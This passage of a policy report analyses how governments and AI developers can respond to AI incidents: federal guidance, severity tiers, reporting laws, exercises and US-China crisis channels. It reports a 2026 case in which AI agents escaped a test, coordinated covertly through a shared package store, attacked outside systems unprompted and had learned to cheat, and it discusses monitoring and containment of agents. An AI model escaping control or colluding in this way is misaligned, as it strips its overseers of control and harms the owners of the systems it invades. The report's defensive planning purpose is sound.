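Each measure that had taken effect by December either built on work from before July or needed very few people to agree. California's legislators had been working on their two bills since early 2025. METR and OpenAI needed only each other's consent, and the White House could act alone. The European Commission gained its power to fine developers 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure because legislators had set that date in the AI Act two years earlier.

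This fits Chatham House's finding that crises speed up existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones, but a single episode cannot prove it. Voluntary guidance is easier to issue than a law, whether or not anyone has prepared, and members of Congress also faced an election in November. The July incident did not cause everything in the table. The visa applications prompted the White House demand, and LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus* attributes the Senate talks largely to an Anthropic researcher who resigned and warned of human extinction.

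The two House bills introduced on 23 July are the closest thing to a fair comparison. One had a public draft seven weeks earlier and the other did not, but neither has passed. A public draft evidently isn't enough to get a bill through Congress if it leaves the hardest political question open. It may still improve the text, since the bill without one is the one that would not have covered the incident that prompted it.

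### The federal guidance of October 2026

Work on the guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA began about a year before the incident. In July 2025, the government's AI Action Plan directed agencies to build AI into their existing incident-response doctrine (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, presentation to NIST workshop, May 2026). The agencies published the guidance 15 months later.

The document sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. Developers first prepare by building technical controls and training their staff. They then monitor their agents and check that the monitoring works. When something goes wrong, they preserve evidence and shut the activity down, and they strengthen containment before restarting. Finally, they coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information with the public. The agencies sensibly list affected parties ahead of the government,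 because the owner of an invaded network can usually act faster than a regulator.

Several of the practices address failures from July. Developers should limit communication between agents to intended channels and, where possible, discard computing infrastructure after one use. OpenAI's agents had coordinated through a shared package store that outlasted any individual agent. Developers should also assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points, and should map every route by which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unobserved. Hoefer adds that the guidance calls for tamper-resistant logs, which would have helped METR's investigators.

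Perhaps the most useful item is a written policy that sets a response for each defined scenario, with software that enforces it automatically. If an agent contacts an unapproved server at 3 a.m., the system can cut its connection without waiting for an engineer to wake up and work out whether they are allowed to stop an expensive test.

The guidance is voluntary and incomplete. It recommends severity scores but leaves a common scoring method to future work, so two developers could score the same escape differently. NIST also says the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users still needs to be clarified.

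### National plans and studies of lost control

The Action Plan also told CISA, the cybersecurity agency, to make a modest change to the playbooks that federal departments use in a cyber emergency. Departmental security chiefs would have to consult the officials in charge of AI.

China has put AI into its general emergency planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI security alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, published a practice guide on emergency response for generative AI services, which covers how to classify, grade and handle incidents.

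A mention in a national plan matters in China because ministries and provinces write their own plans to match. But the TC260 guide covers services that companies offer to users, so it suits a chatbot that leaks personal data better than a group of agents that has escaped from a laboratory test and rented servers abroad.

Researchers have studied that harder case too. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, the study of the US federal government, examined three scenarios: a developer losing control of a model, thieves stealing one, and a model helping someone make a biological weapon. A 2025 report by RAND Europe, a policy research institute, covered only loss of control and divided the response into detecting it, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it. It found weaknesses at each stage, starting with the lack of a shared definition of loss of control. Another RAND study from the same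 year examined how governments could respond to an AI system that had already spread around the world. It considered shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with a nuclear burst at high altitude, and releasing other AI systems to hunt the first one. None of these options looked both reliable and tolerable, which is a strong reason to focus preparation on the first few hours of an incident.

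### Triggers and severity levels

The first step is to agree on what kind of event starts the process. Older definitions do not help much. American law defines a cybersecurity incident mainly as an event that endangers information or a computer system without lawful authority, or that breaks security rules. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing definitions do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

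For example, if a company gives an agent the password to its payment system and the agent sends $2 million to the wrong supplier, a security team looking for intruders may find nothing to report because nobody has broken in. The federal definition of a control incident covers such cases and lists unauthorised financial transactions as an example.

Severity levels then help staff decide how to respond to the event. They work best if an engineer can choose a level within minutes from facts already on the screen, and if the organization has decided in advance who is told at each level and what those people may do without asking permission. The scheme below is only an example.

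| Level | What engineers can see | Who hears at once | What they may do without further permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An agent broke a limit but stayed inside the developer's systems | The developer's own safety team | Stop the test and copy the logs |
| 2 | An agent reached an outside system, and engineers have stopped it | The system's owner and the regulator | Close the access and change passwords |
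| 3 | An agent is still active on outside systems | The national duty desk as well | Shut down related agents and warn other developers |
| 4 | An agent is active in critical infrastructure or in several countries | Ministers and foreign points of contact as well | Disconnect affected networks and send warnings abroad |

The break-in at Hugging Face would have been level 3 while it was going on, and the visa applications level 2. An engineer who is unsure should pick the higher level and lower it later, with no penalty for having been wrong.

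Agreeing on such a scheme takes mostly meeting time. If the roughly 400 people at NIST's workshop all stayed all day, the workshop took about 400 working days, slightly less than two people work in a year.

### Draft legal texts

A law passed in a hurry still needs detailed rules before anyone can obey it. The Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security 90 days to write them, which is optimistic compared with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Congress passed that act in March 2022. It requires companies to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, but only once CISA has finished the rules. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) found that key details were still uncertain in September 2026, four and a half years after the law passed.

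A useful draft therefore includes the rules as well as the bill: the reporting form, the list of covered companies and the name of the office that receives reports. Drafters should also test it against real cases. A few lawyers could check the Kill Switch Act against the known incidents of 2026 in an afternoon. They would see that its exclusion for structured testing excludes the Hugging Face incident, and probably the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip, which also came from tests. Limiting the exclusion to events that stay inside the test would require developers to report escapes but not routine failures.

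The cyber law also gives some idea of what reporting costs. In its 2024 proposal, CISA expected the rules to cover about 316,000 organisations and to cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $400 a year for each organisation. A large AI developer would pay far more, because it would have more to report and more lawyers reviewing each report, but even $400,000 a year, a thousand times the average, would be a small part of its budget.

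### Contacts, authority and secrets

OpenAI's email to an Australian public inbox is the standard example of a missing contact. A hospital that sees strange traffic from an AI company's servers also needs someone at the company to call, and the federal guidance asks developers to set up channels for reports from outsiders. One published address and a rota of engineers would be enough. Somebody should check the contact list every few months, because people change jobs.

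The person who answers an alert needs the authority to act on it. A developer needs a named engineer who is authorized to stop even a very expensive test, and a deputy for when that engineer is unavailable. A government needs a standing written instruction that lets the duty officer act, which takes lawyers a few days to prepare. Leaders may find it harder to accept that someone fairly junior will sometimes act on a false alarm.

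Secrecy between governments and AI developers causes delay in both directions. For example, intelligence officers may know that a foreign government has noticed an AI's escape, while the engineers who could stop it lack security clearances, which take months to get. A 2009 executive order lets an agency head disclose classified information to uncleared people in an emergency, to meet an imminent threat to life or defend the country. Officials could prepare the form for this in advance, or clear two or three engineers at each developer now.

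Companies fear that what they tell the government will be used against them in court. Under a 2002 US law, if a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security information about critical infrastructure in good faith, nobody may use that submission directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Plaintiffs can still obtain the same facts by other means. Congress wrote the law with power grids and pipelines in mind, so AI developers should find out before an emergency whether a report on their agents would qualify.

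### Letting competitors talk

If one developer's agents start attacking others, engineers at rival companies need to speak to each other within the hour, but their lawyers may hesitate to allow it because of antitrust law.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. Courts normally judge an exchange of technical information by weighing its benefits against the harm to competition. A warning about how AI agents escaped is fairly safe because it has an obvious benefit and reveals nothing about prices. An agreement to delay new models is much riskier because it looks like competitors restricting what they sell, and courts condemn the most blatant agreements of that kind without considering their benefits.

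In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, came close to the legal line between lobbying for a slowdown and agreeing to one. LaCasse quotes him promising to build global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". A government could lawfully impose such a standard, and companies may jointly lobby for one. If they agreed among themselves to slow down, they would be relying on a court to accept safety as a justification.

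The United States already has three instruments that could protect safety talks, and they differ a good deal in speed.

The Justice Department can issue a business review letter saying whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. In March 2020 it promised to answer requests about COVID-19 within seven days of receiving the necessary information, and in early April it cleared a plan by five medical suppliers to cooperate on protective equipment. Private plaintiffs can still sue over an arrangement the department has cleared.

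The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts exchanges of cyber threat information between companies from antitrust law. The exemption would probably cover the addresses and methods that escaped agents were using. It is less likely to cover an explanation of how a training method had taught them to cheat, which other developers might need more. Congress also let the law lapse for six weeks in October and November 2025, so companies can't assume it will be in force when an incident happens.

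The Defense Production Act provides the broadest protection. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government sponsors and supervises. But the Federal Emergency Management Agency did not complete such an agreement for the pandemic until August 2020, five months after the national emergency began.

Developers could ask for a business review letter now, describing exactly what they would share in an emergency. Officials could draft a voluntary agreement and leave it unsigned. Preparing both would take perhaps a few months of legal work. Engineers would also need a one-page list of subjects to avoid, such as prices, customers and release dates.

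### Rehearsals

*Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on the news site CyberScoop, argues that government agencies need realistic exercises, not just checklists and response plans, to find their blind spots before an attack exposes them. The cheapest version is a tabletop exercise. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with American intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. With ten players, that takes ten hours of staff time, plus somebody to run it.

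CISA held the first federal exercise on an AI security incident in June 2024. More than 50 experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia, using a little over 200 hours of staff time, not counting travel and preparation. In their scenario, a cyberattack disrupted the behaviour of an AI-enabled system so seriously that someone had to intervene. According to SecurityWeek, participants looked for opportunities to share information, examined how each organisation would respond and noted what to improve. After a second exercise in San Francisco that September, CISA published a playbook in January 2025 on how companies and government can share information about such incidents.

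The Reston exercise produced a useful playbook, and the 50 people who met there will find it easier to call each other. But the exercise treated the AI system only as a target. In July 2026, AI agents were the attackers, and no human had told them to attack. Federal guidance issued two years after the exercise distinguishes between an AI system that is the target of an incident and one that is its source.

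In 2025, RAND described an exercise that was closer to the events of 2026. Players acted as senior American national security officials during a wave of damaging cyberattacks, without knowing at first whether people or uncontrolled AI systems were behind them. Their preferred response depended heavily on who or what was responsible, and they lacked good options if no human was in charge. The exercise suggested a need for faster technical analysis, tougher infrastructure and communication channels set up in advance. Because the players were only imagining themselves in office, the exercise is better evidence of which questions arise than of what a real president would do.

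Problems found in an exercise can also go unfixed. In October 2016, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British rehearsal for an influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity could not cope with a severe pandemic, and it made 22 detailed recommendations. The government had fully carried out only eight of them when COVID-19 arrived. After an exercise, each fix should therefore have a named person responsible for it and a deadline, and a second exercise should test whether the fixes work.

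Organisers can also time the participants. They could give a developer, a federal office and a translator the Chinese port operator case without notice on a Friday evening, and record how many hours they take to have a usable warning ready to send. If the first attempt takes 20 hours and the next takes six, the preparation has made the response faster, which a written plan alone would not show.

### Plans for the wrong crisis

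Critics can argue that past preparation has fit actual incidents poorly. CISA rehearsed for attacks on AI systems, then faced attacks carried out by AI systems. The Kill Switch Act's sponsors wrote it soon after the incident, yet did not address it. Because the technology changes so quickly, plans made in 2026 might fit events in 2028 even less well.

A contact list withstands this objection better than a detailed plan, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose officials think ten kinds of AI incident are equally likely, and they have time to prepare only one thing. A detailed plan for one kind would save 20 hours if that kind occurred and nothing otherwise, an average of two hours. A contact list might save only four hours, but in eight of the ten kinds, an average of 3.2 hours. This comparison treats an hour as equally valuable in every incident. If one kind could kill thousands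 of people, a detailed plan for it might be worth more than the list.

Legal authority can be general in the same way. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations for many kinds of disaster, including ones nobody foresaw when Parliament passed it. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. During COVID-19 the government chose to rely on other laws, some of which it had to write in March 2020, so a government may not use a general power even when it has one. An AI law could include similar time limits, which make hasty mistakes easier to undo.

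In February 2016, eight months before Cygnus, British health officials held a smaller exercise on an outbreak of MERS, which, like COVID-19, is caused by a coronavirus. They discussed quarantine and contact tracing, but when both became central in 2020, the country still had no system for doing either on a large scale. Planning for the wrong disease therefore does not fully explain Britain's failure over COVID-19.

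## How to tell a working measure from a signal

Britain held two pandemic exercises in 2016 but still could not trace contacts on a large scale in early 2020, so the existence of a measure is weak evidence that it will work. Measures against AI risk are harder to judge because governments adopt many of them partly to make an impression. A state may sign a declaration or agree to a hotline to persuade a rival, or its own voters, that it takes the danger seriously. Game theory helps to work out how far the rival should be persuaded, and shows why some measures are useful even when they persuade nobody.

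### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a message that is as easy to send when it is false as when it is true. A government that is secretly automating its nuclear weapons can announce that it will keep people in charge of them just as easily as a government that intends to do so. The lying government might face consequences later if somebody found out, but outsiders have almost no way of checking.

An invented example shows how little a rival learns from such an announcement. Suppose officials think there is a 50 percent chance that another state is sincere about human control, and that 95 of every 100 sincere states and 80 of every 100 insincere ones would sign a declaration. If the state signs, their estimate that it is sincere should rise only to 95 out of 175, or about 54 percent.

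A refusal would be more revealing. Only 5 sincere states refuse, compared with 20 insincere ones, so the chance that a refusing state is sincere drops to 20 percent. Real refusals are less informative because states reject texts for many innocent reasons. Britain and France, for example, voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command three years after promising much the same thing, but probably not because they were hiding an automatic launch system.

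Cheap talk can still be informative when the sender and receiver want similar outcomes, and the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it can convey more detail the closer their interests are. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) describes a later result, that cheap talk about several issues can be informative where cheap talk about one issue would not be. For example, if Chinese officials say only that AI cyberattacks worry them, American officials may suspect them of exaggerating to win concessions. If they say that cyberattacks worry them more than AI-assisted terrorism does, they weaken their bargaining position on terrorism, so they have less reason to lie about the ranking.

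One such message came in 2020, when American officials learned that China's military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) lists this among the cases where a hotline appears to have calmed a crisis. But a general planning a surprise attack could have said the same thing. The reassurance may have worked because neither military wanted a war.

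### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that would burden an insincere sender too much to be worth imitating. Suppose that instead of signing a declaration, states had to admit foreign inspectors to their AI laboratories, and that 60 percent of sincere states would agree but only 10 percent of insincere ones. If half of all states were sincere, a state's agreement would raise the chance that it was sincere from 50 percent to about 86 percent (60 out of 70). Fewer states would agree to inspections than would sign a declaration, but a rival would learn much more from each one that did.

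Thomas Schelling, who also suggested the Moscow hotline, did much to develop this idea. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, explains that the United States took on security commitments around the world after 1945 and needed others to believe it would fight for them. Schelling argued that a state can tie its own hands by making it impossible or very damaging to back out. One of his examples was the American garrison in West Berlin. It was far too small to stop a Soviet attack, but its destruction would have made it very hard for a president to stay out of the war.

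*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes tying hands from sinking costs. A leader who ties his hands makes a public commitment and suffers consequences, mostly at home, only if he fails to keep it. A leader who sinks costs spends money at the outset that he can't recover, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. The model also has outcomes in which leaders never bluff, and Fearon acknowledged he was puzzled that real leaders sometimes do.

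The distinction is less clear in practice. Slantchev argues that military moves do both, since mobilising troops costs money and also makes it harder to back down. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more methods, and CSET has applied all four to AI.

| Method | When the sender pays | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models |
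| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens | Licensing rules, large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Gradually, in the future | Continuing verification, accounting for the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the cost later, depending on what it does | Investment in models whose workings engineers can examine |

A policy statement on AI can therefore be a costly signal, but only if somebody would punish the government for breaking it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that anyone would in an extreme case, where the United States gains an overwhelming advantage from AI and has promised not to use it to threaten other countries' survival. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they thought the country had gained from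 it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant United States might no longer need their cooperation.

They also point out that a country's intentions can change after it has sent an honest signal, because it gets new leaders or because power changes the ones it has. Ordinary declarations have the same problem, as the American reversal on military AI at the UN showed.

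Patell and Guest are more hopeful about less extreme cases. A rival that is unsure whether an overwhelming advantage is possible needs less reassurance, and a modest increase in its confidence might keep it from attacking first. By the same reasoning, a rise from 50 to 54 percent could occasionally matter if the rival was already close to changing its mind.

Low-cost measures are hard to use as signals because an insincere government can usually take them as easily as a sincere one. But such a measure can still be a good signal if an insincere government would lose much more by taking it than a sincere one would. For example, giving early warning of an intrusion would spoil a deliberate attack.

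Publishing safety tests works similarly for companies, because a developer with bad results has more to lose by publishing them. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia cited in a Jewish World Review column. The other five do not necessarily have something to hide. Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that DeepSeek, for instance, reportedly tests its models for the most serious risks without publishing the results.

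Some experimental evidence also supports low-cost signals. Quek found that each of the four methods can make a sender more credible when the costs are high, but that reducible costs can do so even when they are low. An experiment is very different from a real crisis, so this is at most a reason to look for measures with reducible costs.

### Messages that help both sides

A crisis channel is nearly worthless as a costly signal. It would take about ten staff in each capital, which even an insincere government could afford, and a government could agree to it without making any promise it could be caught breaking. The channel can still prevent a war through the messages people send over it.

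Ruhl imagines an American autonomous system that malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm in the South China Sea. An American officer tells the Chinese military that the system's behavior is unintended. This makes China less likely to mistake the malfunction for an attack and retaliate, so both sides gain even if neither comes to trust the other more. For this reason, Ruhl takes the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents as a model for AI.

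The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote before the September 2026 talks that they required mutual self-interest, not mutual trust. China does seem to have such an interest. Lonergan cites a 2021 Chinese position paper warning that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum on the May 2026 summit, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says Chinese officials grew more worried after Anthropic gave a few users access to Mythos, a model that is very good at hacking. They began to fear that American companies would build such tools, withhold them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. She thinks this gives China a real incentive to support crisis communication.

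The argument applies only to accidents, which neither government wants, because a government that has launched a deliberate attack gains from being misunderstood. The recipient of a message cannot always tell an accident from an attack, so the most useful messages are those it can check, or act on safely even if they are false.

### A notification as a chain

Several steps must also succeed before a useful message does any good. Suppose that developers detect 70 percent of serious AI incidents, judge 60 percent of those notifiable, and send 80 percent of those notifications in time, and that recipients act usefully on half of what they receive. These rates are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

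| Step | Rate | Remaining out of 1,000 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The developer detects the incident | 70% | 700 |
| The developer judges it notifiable | 60% | 420 |
| The notification arrives in time | 80% | 336 |
| The recipient acts usefully on it | 50% | 168 |

Only about 17 percent of incidents get a useful response, although no single step looks disastrous. If recipients acted on 80 percent of notifications instead of 50, that share would rise to about 27 percent. If every developer met every deadline and nothing else changed, it would rise to only 21 percent. Whether a company has 72 hours or 15 days to report may therefore matter less than whether anyone at the receiving office can read an agent's logs.

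The steps also affect one another, which multiplying the rates leaves out. Suppose lawmakers widened the trigger so that developers judged 90 percent of detected incidents notifiable. If the office couldn't keep up with the extra reports and acted on only 30 percent of all reports, the total would fall to about 15 percent, slightly worse than before the reform. Improving one step can also help the others, since engineers have more reason to keep reporting when they see officials respond to their reports.

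### Four questions to ask of any measure

These arguments suggest four questions:

1. Does the measure carry information that the receiver lacks? An announcement that almost any state would make carries very little.
2. Can the receiver act on it? In the example, half of the notifications that arrived in time achieved nothing.
3. Would anyone notice a breach? A public promise ties a government's hands only if somebody could find out that it had broken it.
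4. Will people use it when relations are bad? Crises often happen at such times, and China has left calls unanswered during several of them.

The questions are useful partly because people can answer them without knowing what a rival intends. They can be applied to a crisis channel with no agreed trigger, which the United States and China appear to have.

Such a channel could carry new information. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former American officials value talks with China because the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A warning about escaped agents would be more urgent and just as new to its recipient. But without a trigger that requires a warning, the recipient learns nothing from silence. If the two governments had agreed to report every AI agent that entered the other's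 networks, a week without reports would mean that the other side knew of no such agent or was breaking the agreement.

The two governments may also have different incidents in mind. Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, finds that the American debate is about how fast to develop AI safely, while Chinese officials worry more about political control. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on six categories of AI risk, beginning with political security. He warned that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. If someone made such a video with an American model, Beijing might expect a message, while an American duty officer might not consider it an AI incident. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so even a good translation might not prevent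 the misunderstanding.

The recipient could act on a message that included technical details, for example by blocking an agent's traffic, but would find it harder to decide how alarmed to be. An officer in Beijing who received the first message on the line would not know whether the Americans used it for minor faults or only for catastrophes. The officer might alert the leadership unnecessarily or fail to alert it in an emergency.

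No one can notice a breach, because there is no rule to break. If Washington waited a month to mention agents in a Chinese port, it could say that the event hadn't seemed serious enough. A clear trigger for reporting would expose some breaches if it covered agents that entered the other country's networks, since the victims might find the agents themselves. Other breaches would still go unnoticed.

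A channel without a trigger looks weakest when relations are bad. Each message is a separate political decision, so an official who warns China during a dispute over Taiwan has to explain why he chose to, which would be easier if he were following a rule. The channel would therefore work best between governments that are already on good terms, and they might do as well with an ordinary telephone call.

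The missing pieces would not be expensive. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body that would agree on definitions, share information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews would help with breaches, because they would give Chinese officials a regular occasion to ask why they had not been warned.

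### Stepping stones or false comfort

Some commentators on the 2026 measures think modest agreements create habits and make larger agreements possible. Others worry that modest agreements look like progress, reduce the pressure for anything stronger and use up the little political will that exists.

Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Dylan Welch, in German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026), had low expectations for the September summit but thought talks could lay a foundation for more serious coordination. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quoted analysts who said much the same after the summit. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* recommends a working group that starts with low-cost information sharing and "ratchets up"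 into real cooperation. Tsinghua CISS, a university centre for security studies in Beijing, also prefers small practical steps to grand bargains.

Kyle Chan of Brookings made the most practical proposal at an event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). He suggested beginning with "selective sharing" about incidents, some of it from public sources, without first negotiating exactly what each side must disclose. He also said that even a limited official dialogue matters because it shows that China's leaders have approved of engaging. This seems right, and an outsider reading a thin agreement could easily miss that benefit. At the same event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said he expected something short of cooperation but better than unrestrained competition. He thought technical exchanges, for example on how to build test environments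 that actually contain a model, could improve safety without binding either country.

The critics disagree with one another. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, supports crisis channels but warns against signing anything, because talks can drift into binding limits that only honest countries respect. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Japan abandoned after other navies had planned their fleets around it, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union violated by secretly building a huge weapons programme. But both treaties restricted weapons. A country that relied on a hotline and got no warning would be worse informed than it had hoped, but it would not have given up any weapons. The comparison fits declarations better, but only if one side limits what it does because of them.

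R Street and the optimists make almost the same prediction, that small agreements lead to larger ones, and differ mainly over whether this would be good.

Others object that the measures are too small or come too late in the process. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing in the Chinese business publication Caixin, calls the incident channel a good first step but says it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had recommended starting with tests for extreme risks, which it compared to crash tests for cars. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed calls for coordination but said that the urgency required practical solutions, though this was a response for the Future of Life Institute to speeches at the UN, not to the channel. None of them says the channel does harm,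 but their comments suggest how a leader could use such a channel to answer people who want more.

Little evidence so far suggests that the 2026 agreement has reduced the political will to do more. Channing Lee quotes Trump as writing before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", so there was not much will to begin with. An agreement would be more likely to prevent further action under a president who was willing to go further, if advisers could cite it as a reason not to.

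The record only modestly supports the optimists. The hotline agreement of June 1963 came less than two months before the treaty that banned most nuclear tests, but fear left over from the Cuban crisis may explain both. A closer comparison is the agreement on military safety at sea that American and Chinese defence officials signed in 1998, which Godek and Elmgren take as a model. It did not prevent the dispute over the 2001 collision near Hainan, and China has interrupted the meetings more than once. But the talks continued, and in 2014, 16 years after the agreement, the two militaries added rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships. At the same pace, the September 2026 channel would lead to rules in 2042.

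Sheehan named two results that would make the November session worthwhile: a regular, structured dialogue and a way to communicate about cross-border incidents. Chan hoped for both and considered them feasible, but by early December neither government had publicly confirmed that the session had taken place.
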